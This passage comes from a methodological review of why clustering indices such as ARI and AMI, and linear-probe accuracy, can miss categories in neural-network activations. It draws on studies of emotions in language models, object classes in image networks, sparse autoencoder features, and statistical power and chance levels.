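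With k set to 28, the AMI between the k-means clusters and the labels peaked at 0.171 to 0.213, depending on the model. The peak always came in a late layer, 76% to 94% of the way through the network. AMI did not consistently increase with model size.

Iyer and colleagues then varied the number of clusters, k, from 2 to 35 at each model's best layer. The silhouette was highest at k = 2 in all seven models, and the two clusters largely separated positive from negative emotions. When they matched one cluster to positive emotions and the other to negative, the average of the accuracies on positive and on negative comments was 78% to 84%. Neutral and ambiguous comments fit this split less well.

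The dataset's labels also come in coarser versions, with seven emotion families or four sentiment classes. For each version, the researchers recorded how many clusters k-means needed to reach 95% of its highest AMI. They also trained linear probes on 70% of the comments, tuned them on 15% and tested them on the remaining 15%.

| Labels | Clusters needed for 95% of peak AMI | Macro F1 of the probe |
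|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions, including neutral | 13–17 | 0.360–0.404 |
| 7 families, including neutral | 3–6 | 0.514–0.556 |
| 4 sentiment classes | 2–4 | 0.623–0.654 |

F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of a label that are right with the share of comments with that label that it finds. Macro F1 averages this over the labels with equal weight. A score of 0.36 to 0.40 is far from perfect, but a probe that always predicted "neutral" would score only about 0.02 on the 28 emotions. The six larger models' own answers scored only 0.208 to 0.289, even with all 28 labels listed in the prompt, though the probe had the advantage of training on the labels.

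As k increases, the clustering first separates comments by valence and then gradually picks up smaller differences, as one would expect if valence accounts for more variance than any finer emotional distinction. The clustering errors are also far from random. With 28 clusters, two comments with the same emotion landed in the same cluster 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for two different emotions from the same family and about 3% for emotions from different families. Fear and nervousness were one of the three most strongly mixed pairs in every model.

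A graded measure that does not use the clusters gives a consistent result. Iyer and colleagues averaged the activations for each emotion and compared the averages by cosine similarity. In all seven models, emotions from the same family had more similar averages than emotions from different families (p ≤ 0.001 in six models and p = 0.0115 in the seventh).

It is less clear that the probe recovers much more than the clustering does, because AMI and macro F1 are on different scales. The probe's predictions also partition the comments, so AMI can be computed for them too. A classifier that is right 40% of the time on 28 equally common emotions, and spreads its errors evenly, would have an AMI of about 0.20 with the labels, which is within the range that k-means reached. It would put two comments with the same emotion in the same group 17% of the time and two comments with different emotions in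 the same group 3% of the time, and these rates are also close to those for k-means.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the real labels are very unevenly distributed and real errors tend to fall on related emotions. But it means that an AMI of 0.2 and a macro F1 of 0.4 do not necessarily conflict. Computing the AMI of the probe's own predictions would measure the actual gap between the probe and the clustering. The finding that broad distinctions dominate the clusters does not depend on this comparison.

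Iyer and colleagues call the pattern "overcompression" relative to the 28 labels and offer two possible explanations. The models may represent some of the finer distinctions only weakly, or they may represent them in a continuous or hierarchical arrangement that k-means cannot express. Iyer and colleagues regard the probe results as partial support for the second explanation.

Another of their measurements supports this. The average activations of the 28 emotions spread over roughly 8 to 12 effective dimensions, whereas they would occupy about one if the models arranged emotions only from negative to positive. Some of that spread may be noise, because a few of the averages come from very few comments (39 for grief and 51 for pride, compared with 12,823 for neutral).

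The probe results do not establish whether the network distinguishes closely related emotions. A probe that sorts all 28 labels at once can reach a respectable score without distinguishing fear from nervousness, and the researchers did not train probes on such pairs. The labels may be part of the difficulty, since the GoEmotions annotators agreed relatively poorly on nervousness. Neutral comments dominated the data, which may also have shaped the clusters, and the researchers did not repeat the full analysis on a balanced sample. The tendency of related emotions to share clusters was weaker and less consistent with another clustering method. The researchers also chose the layer for the probes by its clustering score, using data that included the probes' test comments.

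The position of the activation also had a large effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, the peak AMI fell from 0.171 to 0.045 when the researchers averaged over the comment's tokens instead of using the last position of the prompt. Reblitz-Richardson averaged over tokens, so the difference between the moral and emotion results may come partly from this choice rather than from how language models treat morality and emotion.

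### Object classes in image networks

The image generator iGPT is a more extreme case. Its clusters had an ARI of essentially zero with 300 object classes at every layer, and it learned only to predict the pixels of an image one after another. Chen and co-authors, who built it, nonetheless found that linear probes could classify images from its activations, and that the middle layers worked best.

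*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* used its density-peak method rather than k-means. This method needs sparser regions between the categories, but no category has to dominate the variance. Around layer 20 of iGPT, only about ten of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbors show the same class. The classes therefore overlap, and the method finds no boundaries between them.

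The thesis reports the same analysis for networks trained to classify images, using 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes. Its figures show how the ARI changes as the classes become more orderly.

| Network and layer | Nearest neighbors in the same class | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| iGPT, layer 20 | 35% | About 0 |
| AlexNet, output | 37% | 0.05 |
| ResNet152, layer 145 | 20% | 0.02 |
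| ResNet152, layer 148 | 50% | 0.12 |
| ResNet152, layer 151 | 70% | 0.4 |
| ResNet152, output | 83% | About 0.6 |
| VGG19, output | 80% | 0.33 |
| Vision Transformer, output | 75% | About 0.55 |

AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, is the most useful comparison for iGPT. Its output layer contains one number for each of 1,000 classes, and the largest number corresponds to the correct class for 56.5% of test images. The class can therefore be read fairly well from the same layer where the ARI is only 0.05. The accuracy and the ARI come from different sets of images, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

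In ResNet152, the accuracy of a linear probe for the 300 classes rises almost steadily through the network, while the ARI stays near zero until about layer 142 and then climbs steeply over the last dozen layers. A researcher who had only the ARI might conclude that the network recognizes objects in a sudden final step, even though the probe results show class information building up well before then.

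Part of the reason is that structure coarser or finer than the labels adds little to the ARI. If a clustering divided the 90,000 photographs into two halves, each containing 150 complete classes, its ARI with the 300 classes would be less than 0.01. Similarly, if half the photographs showed animals and half showed objects, thirty clusters of 3,000 photographs, each containing only animals or only objects, would have an ARI of 0.07 with that two-way division.

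Around layer 20 of iGPT, most clusters of 100 to 3,000 photographs were more than 95% animals or more than 95% objects, yet the ARI between the clustering and the division into animals and objects was essentially zero. The ARI correctly shows that the two partitions match poorly, but it reveals little about what the network has learned.

VGG19 and the Vision Transformer have about equally orderly neighborhoods, but the ARI is 0.33 for VGG19 and about 0.55 for the Vision Transformer. In VGG19, the method left most of the 57,000 photographs in large peaks that mix several classes. In the Vision Transformer's output, it found many more peaks, most of them dominated by a single class. The ARI thus depends on whether sparse regions separate neighboring classes, as well as on whether photographs of the same class lie close together.

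### Word categories and sparse features

Clustering does recover some categories well. An earlier study by Shani and co-authors took words from psychologists' lists of examples for categories such as birds, and grouped them by their similarity in language models. The clusters broadly matched the human categories, both for activations and for static embeddings, the fixed list of numbers that a model stores for each token. The models were worse at reproducing typicality, such as people's judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The success with categories fits the variance argument, since category membership is probably one of the largest differences between words on such lists.

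Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, asked whether sparse autoencoders would improve on this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, so one might expect human categories to stand out more clearly in them.

For each word, the researchers recorded which features were active. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for either. They then clustered the words with k-medoids, a relative of k-means that uses actual items as centers, and computed the AMI with the human categories. The sparse features recovered the categories no better than the original activations did. In many settings, the sparse features' best AMI was below the best for static embeddings.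 Similarity in active features was also essentially uncorrelated with human typicality rankings.

Two things may have limited how well the sparse features performed. Recording only whether a feature is active ignores how strongly it is active, so the similarity measure is cruder than the one for the original activations. The set of active features is also quite unstable. When Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of a noun, typically 20% to 60% of the features active for the noun alone were no longer active. By this measure, a yellow shovel can therefore look considerably less like a shovel, even though it is still one.

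Sparse features are more helpful when the researcher selects among them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. With ordinary text embeddings, whose individual numbers have no readable meaning, the solutions fell into groups by subject: time and distance, money, or counting objects. The researchers then clustered the solutions using sparse features from Llama 3.3 70B, keeping only the 500 whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning". The new groups reflected how the solutions were written. Solutions in one group proceeded with "first" and "then", those in another connected their steps with "so" and "since", and those in a third consisted of direct calculation.

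The texts differed in style, but they differed more in subject matter. In the ordinary embeddings, groups by style were only slightly tighter than random groups of solutions, with z-scores between −2 and −4, while groups by subject had z-scores between −16 and −46. Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. The selected features followed each of these properties more precisely than the ordinary embeddings, which grouped the paragraphs by topic.

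This supports the explanation that larger sources of variation hide the category, but the comparison was not controlled. The ordinary embeddings came from a different model, so the two sets of clusters differ in more than feature selection. A cleaner test would cluster the same model's features before and after selection.

A researcher who chooses features by their descriptions also uses information about what they hope to find. The resulting clusters show that the texts can be grouped by style once all other features are excluded. In that respect the method is closer to a probe than to unsupervised clustering, and its success is not evidence that the network organizes the texts mainly by style.

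## How clustering settings create or remove a null result

To compute an ARI value from a table of activations, a researcher chooses the labels, the number of clusters, the algorithm, the activation that represents each input, the mix of categories and the chance level. Any of these choices can push the score toward zero without any change in the network.

### The level of the labels

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) used the density-peak method to cluster representations of photographs in ResNet152, the image classifier discussed above. They scored the same clusters against both the 300 object classes and the coarse division into animals and artifacts, which covers about 95% of the images in the full dataset.

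From layer 97 to layer 142, two large clusters held almost all the photographs, one mostly animals and the other mostly artifacts. The ARI with the coarse labels reached 0.22, and the ARI with the 300 classes was about 0. After layer 142, the two clusters broke up into many small ones. The ARI with the coarse labels fell to 0, and the ARI with the 300 classes rose to 0.55.

The network still distinguishes animals from artifacts in its last layers, though the coarse result alone might suggest otherwise. When Doimo and colleagues joined the output clusters step by step, starting with those separated by the shallowest dips in density, the animal clusters formed a tree that first divides mammals from other animals and then separates groups such as dogs, birds and reptiles. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* also reports that a linear probe for animals and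 objects reaches its highest accuracy around layer 124 and maintains it in later layers.

The coarse ARI falls because clusters much finer than the labels score low even when they are pure, as in the earlier example of thirty clusters. More generally, suppose there are K equally common categories and the clustering divides each into s pure clusters of equal size. With many items, the labels join a share 1/K of all pairs and the clusters join a share 1/(Ks), all of which the labels join too. The ARI is then

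2(1 − 1/K) / (1 + s − 2/K).

For two categories this equals 1/s, or 0.007 for a perfect clustering into 150 classes of animals and 150 of artifacts.

To check for this problem, a researcher can merge the clusters up the tree and compute the ARI at each level. The researcher can also measure the share of each cluster that belongs to its most common category, but needs to compare it with the share under shuffled labels, because very small clusters can be pure by chance.

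### The number of clusters

The same formula gives the highest ARI one can expect when k is too large, even if no cluster mixes two categories.

| Equally common categories | 2 clusters per category | 5 clusters per category | 10 clusters per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 28 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The ARI is symmetric, so the formula also covers a k that is too small, with K as the number of clusters and s as the number of complete categories in each. In the emotion study, the silhouette was highest at two clusters, and two clusters cannot reach an ARI above 0.07 against 28 equally common labels. Choosing k by silhouette can therefore produce a null result for fine categories simply because a broader division has wider gaps.

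Density-based methods determine the number of clusters from the data, but the result depends on other settings. The density-peak method merges two peaks unless the density between them dips by more than sampling error would explain, and a threshold sets how strict this test is. In the image classifier VGG19, the coarse ARI was highest at a layer with two large clusters. The next step, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, moved these clusters closer together without mixing their contents, but the method merged them and the coarse ARI dropped. The number of clusters also depends on how many neighbors the method uses to estimate density. On the raw photographs, using 30 neighbors for every point gave four peaks, while adapting the number to each point gave 49.

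Sweeping k or the threshold shows whether a low score is specific to one setting. Reporting the formula's ceiling next to each score would also help.

### The algorithm

Ganziuk, Humonen and colleagues (2026), in *MythoSemantic*, ran seven clustering algorithms on the same 28 religious and mythological works, all in English translation. They cut the works into 25,671 overlapping fragments and used five embedding models to turn each fragment into a vector. The labels were the works' 22 traditions. The table gives the ARI for three of the models.

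| Algorithm | BGE-M3 | E5-large-v2 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| BIRCH | 0.41 | No result | 0.25 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Spectral clustering | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| MeanShift | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| OPTICS | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The first four algorithms had to return 22 clusters. The last three look for dense regions and choose the number themselves.

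HDBSCAN scored 0.019 on MiniLM, the smallest of the five models, but this null result came from the algorithm. On the same model, MeanShift scored 0.53 and spectral clustering scored 0.45. HDBSCAN found only three clusters, which carried so little information about the traditions that one of them probably held nearly everything. Ganziuk and colleagues conclude that MiniLM "fails to form usable structure altogether" and suggest that a model needs some minimum capacity, but their own MeanShift and spectral clustering results contradict this.

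Ganziuk and colleagues attribute the low k-means scores on the other models to the fixed number of clusters. But spectral clustering was also set to 22 clusters, and it scored between 0.73 and 0.89 on the four larger models. A more likely cause is that k-means tends to split large, spread-out groups, and the traditions differ greatly in size. Hinduism includes the *Mahabharata* and the *Ramayana*, while Taoism has only the short *Tao Te Ching*.

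The high scores also need caution. Of the 22 traditions, 18 consist of a single book. Neighboring fragments share text, so a method that links each item to its close neighbors can follow a book from beginning to end. The clusters may therefore partly reflect individual books and translators. OPTICS and HDBSCAN also leave some fragments unassigned. With one model, OPTICS scored 0.91 but left 40% of the fragments unassigned, and the paper does not state how the ARI treats them. If they are excluded, the score covers only the fragments that were easier to cluster.

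The algorithms may not have had the same input. On BGE-M3, the silhouette was about 0.02 to 0.03 for k-means, BIRCH and spectral clustering, but at least 0.47 for the other four, and the larger models show a similar split. One would expect this if the other four ran on vectors reduced to fewer dimensions. The comparison between k-means and spectral clustering is therefore the most reliable in the table.

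k-means can also fail because of its random starting positions. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, compares algorithms on artificial data with 100 known clusters. k-means put 18 of its centers in the wrong places, and a genetic algorithm with the same objective misplaced none. Repeating k-means from many starting positions and keeping the best solution reduces this risk. It does not help when the best solution itself cuts across the categories, so a null result from k-means needs a second algorithm that works on a different principle.

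### The activation that represents each input

For a language model, the researcher has to reduce the activations of each input's tokens to a single vector. Averaging over the tokens can hide a category from k-means. Suppose two equally common categories differ by 10 units along one direction, but only at one token, and all other directions vary independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 2. At that token, the gap is 5 standard deviations, well above the 1.6 above which k-means recovers the categories. Averaging over 25 tokens divides the gap by 25 but the standard deviation only by 5, so both become 0.4. The gap is then only 1 standard deviation, and k-means no longer recovers the categories.

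If every token carries the difference, averaging makes the groups easier to separate, because the gap stays at 10 while the standard deviation falls to 0.4. Neither averaging nor using a single token is safe in general. In the emotion study, averaging cut the peak AMI to about a quarter. The thesis also mixes the two methods when it compares image networks, averaging over the sequence for iGPT but using a single summary token for the Vision Transformer. Running the clustering and a probe with both methods on each network would separate the effect of pooling from a difference between networks.

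The text around the input matters as much. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) clustered activations at the last token of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. With the question alone, the ARI between clusters and subjects in Llama 3 8B stayed below 0.27. When five worked examples preceded the question, it reached 0.82, with the same weights, questions and labels. The dataset supplies only five such examples per subject, so some of the increase may come from text shared by prompts on the same subject. Even so, a low score for the bare question is weak evidence about what the same network does with a longer prompt.

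### Class balance, and the choice between ARI and AMI

The number of exam questions also varied widely by subject. The median subject had 152 questions and the largest had 1,534, so the largest would have supplied about 100 times as many same-subject pairs. Doimo and colleagues therefore kept at most 200 questions per subject, which reduces that ratio to less than two.

When a researcher cannot even out the categories, the choice between ARI and AMI becomes important. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, show that both belong to one family. Let n be the number of items that a given cluster shares with a given category, and let a and b be the sizes of the clusters and categories. Then

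score = [Σ f(n) − expected] / [½(Σ f(a) + Σ f(b)) − expected],

where "expected" is the chance level of Σ f(n). The ARI uses f(n) = n², and the AMI uses f(n) = n log n. A group of 70 therefore counts 49 times as much as a group of 10 in the ARI, but only about 13 times as much in the AMI.

The first two rows below come from cross-tables in Romano and colleagues and use three categories of 50 items each. The other rows use categories of 70, 10, 10 and 10 items.

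| Clustering | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal categories: one recovered exactly, the other two 88% correct | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Equal categories: none recovered exactly, 93% correct overall | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Unequal: large category intact, three small ones merged | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Unequal: small categories intact, large one cut in two | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Unequal: small categories intact, large one cut into seven | 0.17 | 0.53 |

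When the categories are equal in size, the ARI is higher for the clustering with fewer errors overall, and the AMI is higher for the one with a pure cluster. These differences are small but become large when the categories are unequal in size. The third clustering does not separate the small categories at all, yet its ARI is 0.88. The last clustering isolates every small category perfectly and never mixes two categories, but its ARI is 0.17.

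Romano and colleagues recommend the ARI when the reference categories are large and equal in size, and the AMI when they are unequal and some are small. Many sets of labels for network activations are unequal in this way, including the emotion labels, where neutral comments far outnumber those expressing grief. The choice of index also matters for the religious texts, where k-means with BGE-M3 had an ARI of 0.32 but a normalized mutual information of 0.65. Normalized mutual information is the AMI without the chance correction, which would change little with this many fragments. k-means therefore recovered more about the traditions than one would conclude from the ARI alone.

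Information-based scores can mislead in the other direction by staying high when clusters are misplaced. In Fränti's example, normalized mutual information was 0.96 even though 18 centers were misplaced. Fränti prefers to count the misplaced clusters, because that number has a direct meaning, and recommends the pair-set index when every cluster should have equal weight. For a claim about particular categories, the cross-table of clusters and categories is more informative than any single score.

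### The chance level

The ARI's chance level is 0 for a single comparison, but researchers often report the highest ARI from several comparisons, which has a chance level above 0. Xu (2026) gives an example in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between tokens. Xu measured how sharply each head in OLMoE focused on a single token across 2,000 texts, grouped heads whose focus rose and fell together, and compared the groups with known types of head.

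Across all the texts, the ARI was 0.006, and it never exceeded 0.05 for any number of clusters Xu tried. Xu then divided the texts into four sets by which of the model's subnetworks processed them, and repeated the analysis within each set. The highest ARI among the four sets was 0.191.

To estimate what chance would produce, Xu randomly divided the same texts into four sets, ten times, and recorded the highest score each time. These scores averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151. The observed 0.191 is about three standard deviations above that average, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison with 0 would suggest. With only ten random divisions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. Several hundred divisions would show whether 0.191 is higher than chance would produce. Xu also disabled one group of heads found in the best set, and the model's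 predictions improved, so the group does not seem to be useful.

The same correction applies to a maximum over layers, values of k or algorithms. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire search and records its best score. The choice of statistic can also bias the search. When Romano and colleagues compared random partitions of 100 items with a fixed reference, picking the best match by unadjusted mutual information strongly favored partitions with many clusters. Correcting for chance reduced this bias, most effectively for the ARI.

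The definition of a random partition is also open to dispute. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, point out that the ARI's baseline holds cluster sizes fixed, whereas k-means fixes only the number of clusters. Suppose two unrelated partitions each divide the items into groups of 90% and 10%. They agree on about 70% of pairs. The usual ARI is 0, because this is the agreement expected by chance for groups of those sizes. If the baseline is instead every possible division into two groups, most of which are nearly even, the expected agreement is 50% and the score becomes 0.41.

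*Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* also criticizes the assumption of fixed cluster sizes, because no clustering algorithm fixes them, and bases its correction on a multinomial model instead. Romano and colleagues show that a multinomial approximation comes close to the usual correction when there are many items per cell of the cross-table. The moral study had at most 48 cells for 240 sentences, or as few as five sentences per cell on average, so the choice of model could matter slightly there. For testing whether clusters and labels are related, fixed sizes seem the better baseline, since shuffling the labels breaks the link between the two partitions and changes nothing else. In the example above, the 0.41 reflects only that both partitions are lopsided.

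A score near zero can also differ from chance. As the number of items grows, the scores of unrelated partitions concentrate more tightly around 0. With 90,000 photographs, an ARI of 0.02 can be far outside the range that shuffled labels produce. In that case the relation is real, though weak by this measure.

### Soft clusters and fuzzy versions of the ARI

Soft (or fuzzy) clustering gives each item a degree of membership in every cluster, with the degrees adding up to 1, so an item that lies between two clusters can belong partly to both. The ordinary ARI cannot use these degrees, so researchers usually assign each item to its strongest cluster first. Amodio, d'Ambrosio and colleagues (2015) note in *Adjusted Concordance Index* that this can turn very different soft partitions into the same hard one.

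Their index keeps the degrees of membership. For each pair of items, it measures how similar their memberships are, from 0 to 1, in each of the two partitions. The agreement on that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two similarities. The index averages this over all pairs and corrects for chance by shuffling the pairwise similarities. Unlike several earlier fuzzy versions of the Rand index, it gives 1 when comparing a partition with itself. On hard partitions it agrees with the ARI almost exactly.

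A small example shows the difference. Two runs of a soft clustering give four items these memberships in the first of two clusters:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both runs place items 2 and 3 near the middle, between the two clusters. When each item is assigned to a single cluster, the first run groups items 2 and 3 with item 1 and the second groups them with item 4, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is −0.33. The adjusted concordance index, which compares the graded memberships, is 0.59.

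A fuzzy index therefore helps when many items lie near a boundary and small shifts in membership change the hard clusters. It can't recover a category that the soft clusters don't reflect. If the labels remain hard, it also removes only one of the two cuts, and in example A the cut in the labels alone removed more than half of the correlation. Where several people have labeled each item, the share who chose each label could serve as a soft label, so that borderline items don't have to be assigned to a single group in either the clusters or the labels.

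## Why probe accuracy misses weak, saturated or shifted signals

A linear probe avoids many of the problems with clustering because it is trained to find the labeled property wherever it lies in the activations. But its accuracy can stay at chance even when the activations contain the property, or stay the same while the network changes. This often happens because calculating accuracy reduces the probe's scores to right and wrong answers.

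### Weak signals and discarded margins

An item's margin is the distance between its score and the probe's threshold. Accuracy does not measure this margin, so an item that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as one far beyond it.

This matters most when the signal is weak. Suppose a researcher tests a trained probe on 40 new items, 20 from each class. A probe at chance gets 25 or more right 7.7% of the time and 26 or more right 4.0% of the time, so a probe needs 26 correct answers, or 65%, to beat chance at the 5% level. If the probe's true accuracy is 60%, the test will miss the effect 68% of the time.

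A test that uses the scores themselves is more sensitive. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, an accuracy of 60% means the class averages are 0.51 standard deviations apart. A t-test, which compares the two averages, detects this difference in 47% of such samples. To detect it 80% of the time, the t-test needs about 100 items and the accuracy test about 155. For weak signals in general, the accuracy test needs π/2, or 1.57, times as many items as the t-test.

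Testing whether AUROC exceeds 0.5 amounts to a rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the scores and needs about 5% more items than the t-test to reach the same power.

Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy in the Neurosciences*, describe an experiment where the two kinds of test give conflicting results on the same data. Participants watched one suspect lie and another tell the truth. The experimenters then flashed a picture of one suspect too briefly for conscious recognition and asked participants to sort a word such as "honest" or "deceitful". Participants responded 4.4 milliseconds faster on average when the word matched the suspect, a significant difference (p = 0.03).

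Individual response times, however, had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds. Franz and von Luxburg built two classifiers that guessed from a single response time whether the word matched the suspect. The classifiers were right 50.6% and 49.3% of the time. A gap of 0.03 standard deviations between the mean response times limits accuracy to about 50.6%. Across the 66 participants, even the better classifier's accuracy does not differ significantly from 50% (p ≈ 0.07), so a researcher who tested only accuracy would have reported a null result.

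Franz and von Luxburg were warning against the opposite mistake. The original investigators had treated the significant difference as evidence that people unconsciously detect lies accurately, but an accuracy of 50.6% contradicts that. In networks too, a significant difference in scores shows that the activations contain some information about a property, but that information may be far too weak to classify single inputs.

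### What accuracy costs in many dimensions

The calculation above assumes the probe is already trained. In practice the researcher also needs data to train it, and that data often has about as many dimensions as items, or more. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, simulated this situation with 40 samples in 23 dimensions, where the two classes differed by the same amount in every dimension. They compared seven tests based on the accuracy of linear classifiers with nine that compare the two groups directly, including Hotelling's test, which extends the t-test to many dimensions.

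The direct tests had more power than the accuracy tests, especially for signals of intermediate strength. This advantage was similar with ten times as many samples and dimensions, but less clear for data with many extreme values. Accuracy tests lose some power because accuracy changes in coarse steps. With 40 test items, for example, a cutoff of 26 correct gives a false-positive rate of 4.0%, below the 5% allowed. An earlier version of the study, *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017), corrected for this by deciding borderline cases at random, but the accuracy tests gained little power.

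When the classes differed along a direction in which the data varied little, neither direct tests nor accuracy-based tests had a clear advantage, and the best tests were those without regularization. Regularization stabilizes a test when data are scarce, but it can hide differences along low-variance directions. A researcher who replaces accuracy with a direct test may therefore still miss a property that accounts for a small share of the variance.

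Rosenblatt and colleagues also analyzed brain scans of about 200 people who each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. A direct test found 1,232 small regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound, while a test of classifier accuracy found 441 under the same error control. The accuracy test missed 833 of the regions that the direct test found, and found only 42 that the direct test did not.

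*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) gives a more general, theoretical estimate of the loss for linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier that relies on the difference between the class means. It assumes that the classes are normally distributed with the same known covariance, and that half the items are used for training and half for testing. For a difference of fixed size, the accuracy test and the best possible test both need a number of items that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The accuracy test is therefore rate-optimal, meaning that it needs more items than the best test by only a constant factor.

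Rosenblatt and colleagues put this factor at 2π in their 2017 version, so that the accuracy test would need at least 6.3 times as many samples. The formulas do not support that figure. Let n be the number of items per class, d the number of dimensions and Ψ the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. For weak signals, the power is Φ(S − 1.64) at the 5% level, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and S is the strength of the evidence. Ramdas and colleagues give

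S = nΨ² / √(8d) for the best test, and S = nΨ² / √(16πd) for the accuracy test.

The ratio is √(2π), or about 2.5. Since S is proportional to n, the accuracy test would need about 2.5 times as many items. The ratio would have to be squared, giving 2π, only if S grew with the square root of n.

Even 2.5 is too high, because Ramdas and colleagues used 1/(2n) for the variance of the error rate, as if there were only n/2 test items. The researcher tests the classifier on n/2 items from each class, or n in total, so the variance is about 1/(4n). With this variance, S for the accuracy test is nΨ² / √(8πd), and the ratio falls to √π, or 1.77. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021), the published version of their work, gives this lower figure, and the published article by Rosenblatt and colleagues no longer contains the 2π estimate.

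The factor of 1.77 is the product of two factors: 1.41 from dividing the data into training and test halves, and 1.25 from discarding the margins. A researcher who splits the data but compares average scores on the test half avoids the second factor. Under these assumptions, the accuracy test has the most power with an even split, and the total factor rises to 2.2 with the 80/20 training/test split used for Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes.

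These factors apply to large samples, and the loss can be greater in small ones. But Kim, Ramdas and colleagues prove that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by some fixed amount, the power of the accuracy test approaches 1 as the sample grows. They recommend a direct test when data are scarce and the researcher knows what kind of difference to expect, and a classifier when data are abundant and the difference is hard to specify. Researchers who study networks can often generate thousands more inputs with little effort, so they can make up for a twofold loss more easily than neuroscientists can.

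If a claim is about a particular classifier, only that classifier's performance can test it. For these cases, Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend larger test sets, stronger regularization than one would choose for prediction, and repeated random resampling of the training and test items.

### Tests that cannot reject

More data do not help if the test cannot produce a small p-value. A permutation test reassigns the labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of assignments that score at least as well as the real one. The real assignment is included in that count, so the p-value can never be smaller than 1 divided by the number of distinct assignments.

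Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. In the moral study, Reblitz-Richardson compared the average cosine between probe directions for pairs in the same group with the average for pairs in different groups. There are only ten ways to divide the six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. The observed p-values in OLMo-2 1B ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across layers.

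More sentences would have made the cosines more precise but left the smallest possible p-value at 0.10. Only more categories can lower it. Seven categories split into groups of three and four, or eight split into two groups of four, allow 35 divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.029.

The ranking of the ten divisions still provides some evidence. The predicted division ranked fourth or lower at every layer, so at least three others always fit the directions better. It is therefore unlikely to be the main way the model arranges the foundations, though a weaker grouping remains possible.

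The same study also included a test with enough units to detect a difference. It used 15 kinds of moral dilemma, each of which sets two foundations against each other. Probe directions were more similar between dilemmas that share a foundation than between dilemmas that do not (mean cosines of 0.273 and 0.196, permutation p = 0.0001).

When there are too many assignments to list, researchers draw a random sample of them, and the smallest possible p-value becomes 1 divided by one more than the number drawn. This can matter when they test many layers. A simple correction for 16 layers lowers the required p-value from 0.05 to 0.003125, which takes at least 319 random assignments to reach.

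### When accuracy stops rising

Accuracy also stops being useful for comparisons once it approaches 100%. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion to the moral study, follows OLMo-2 1B across 37 checkpoints from early training. Probes that separate moral from neutral sentences averaged 94% accuracy at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000.

Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations to look for changes that accuracy might miss, and recorded the lowest noise level at which accuracy fell below 60%. This critical noise depends on the margins, which are the items' distances from the boundary between "yes" and "no". If every item has margin m and the noise has standard deviation σ in each dimension, the probe's accuracy is Φ(m/σ), which falls below 60% when σ exceeds about 4m. If two probes score 100% but one has margins five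 times as wide, its critical noise is also five times as high.

Average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, long after accuracy had leveled off, but this fall disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to a standard size. Critical noise depends on the overall size of the activations. Doubling every activation doubles the margins without separating the classes any better relative to their spread. After rescaling, critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000, so relative margins did not change much while accuracy was flat.

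The same correction affects comparisons between layers. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones before rescaling, and about twice as much after it. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that even the remaining difference reflects robustness.

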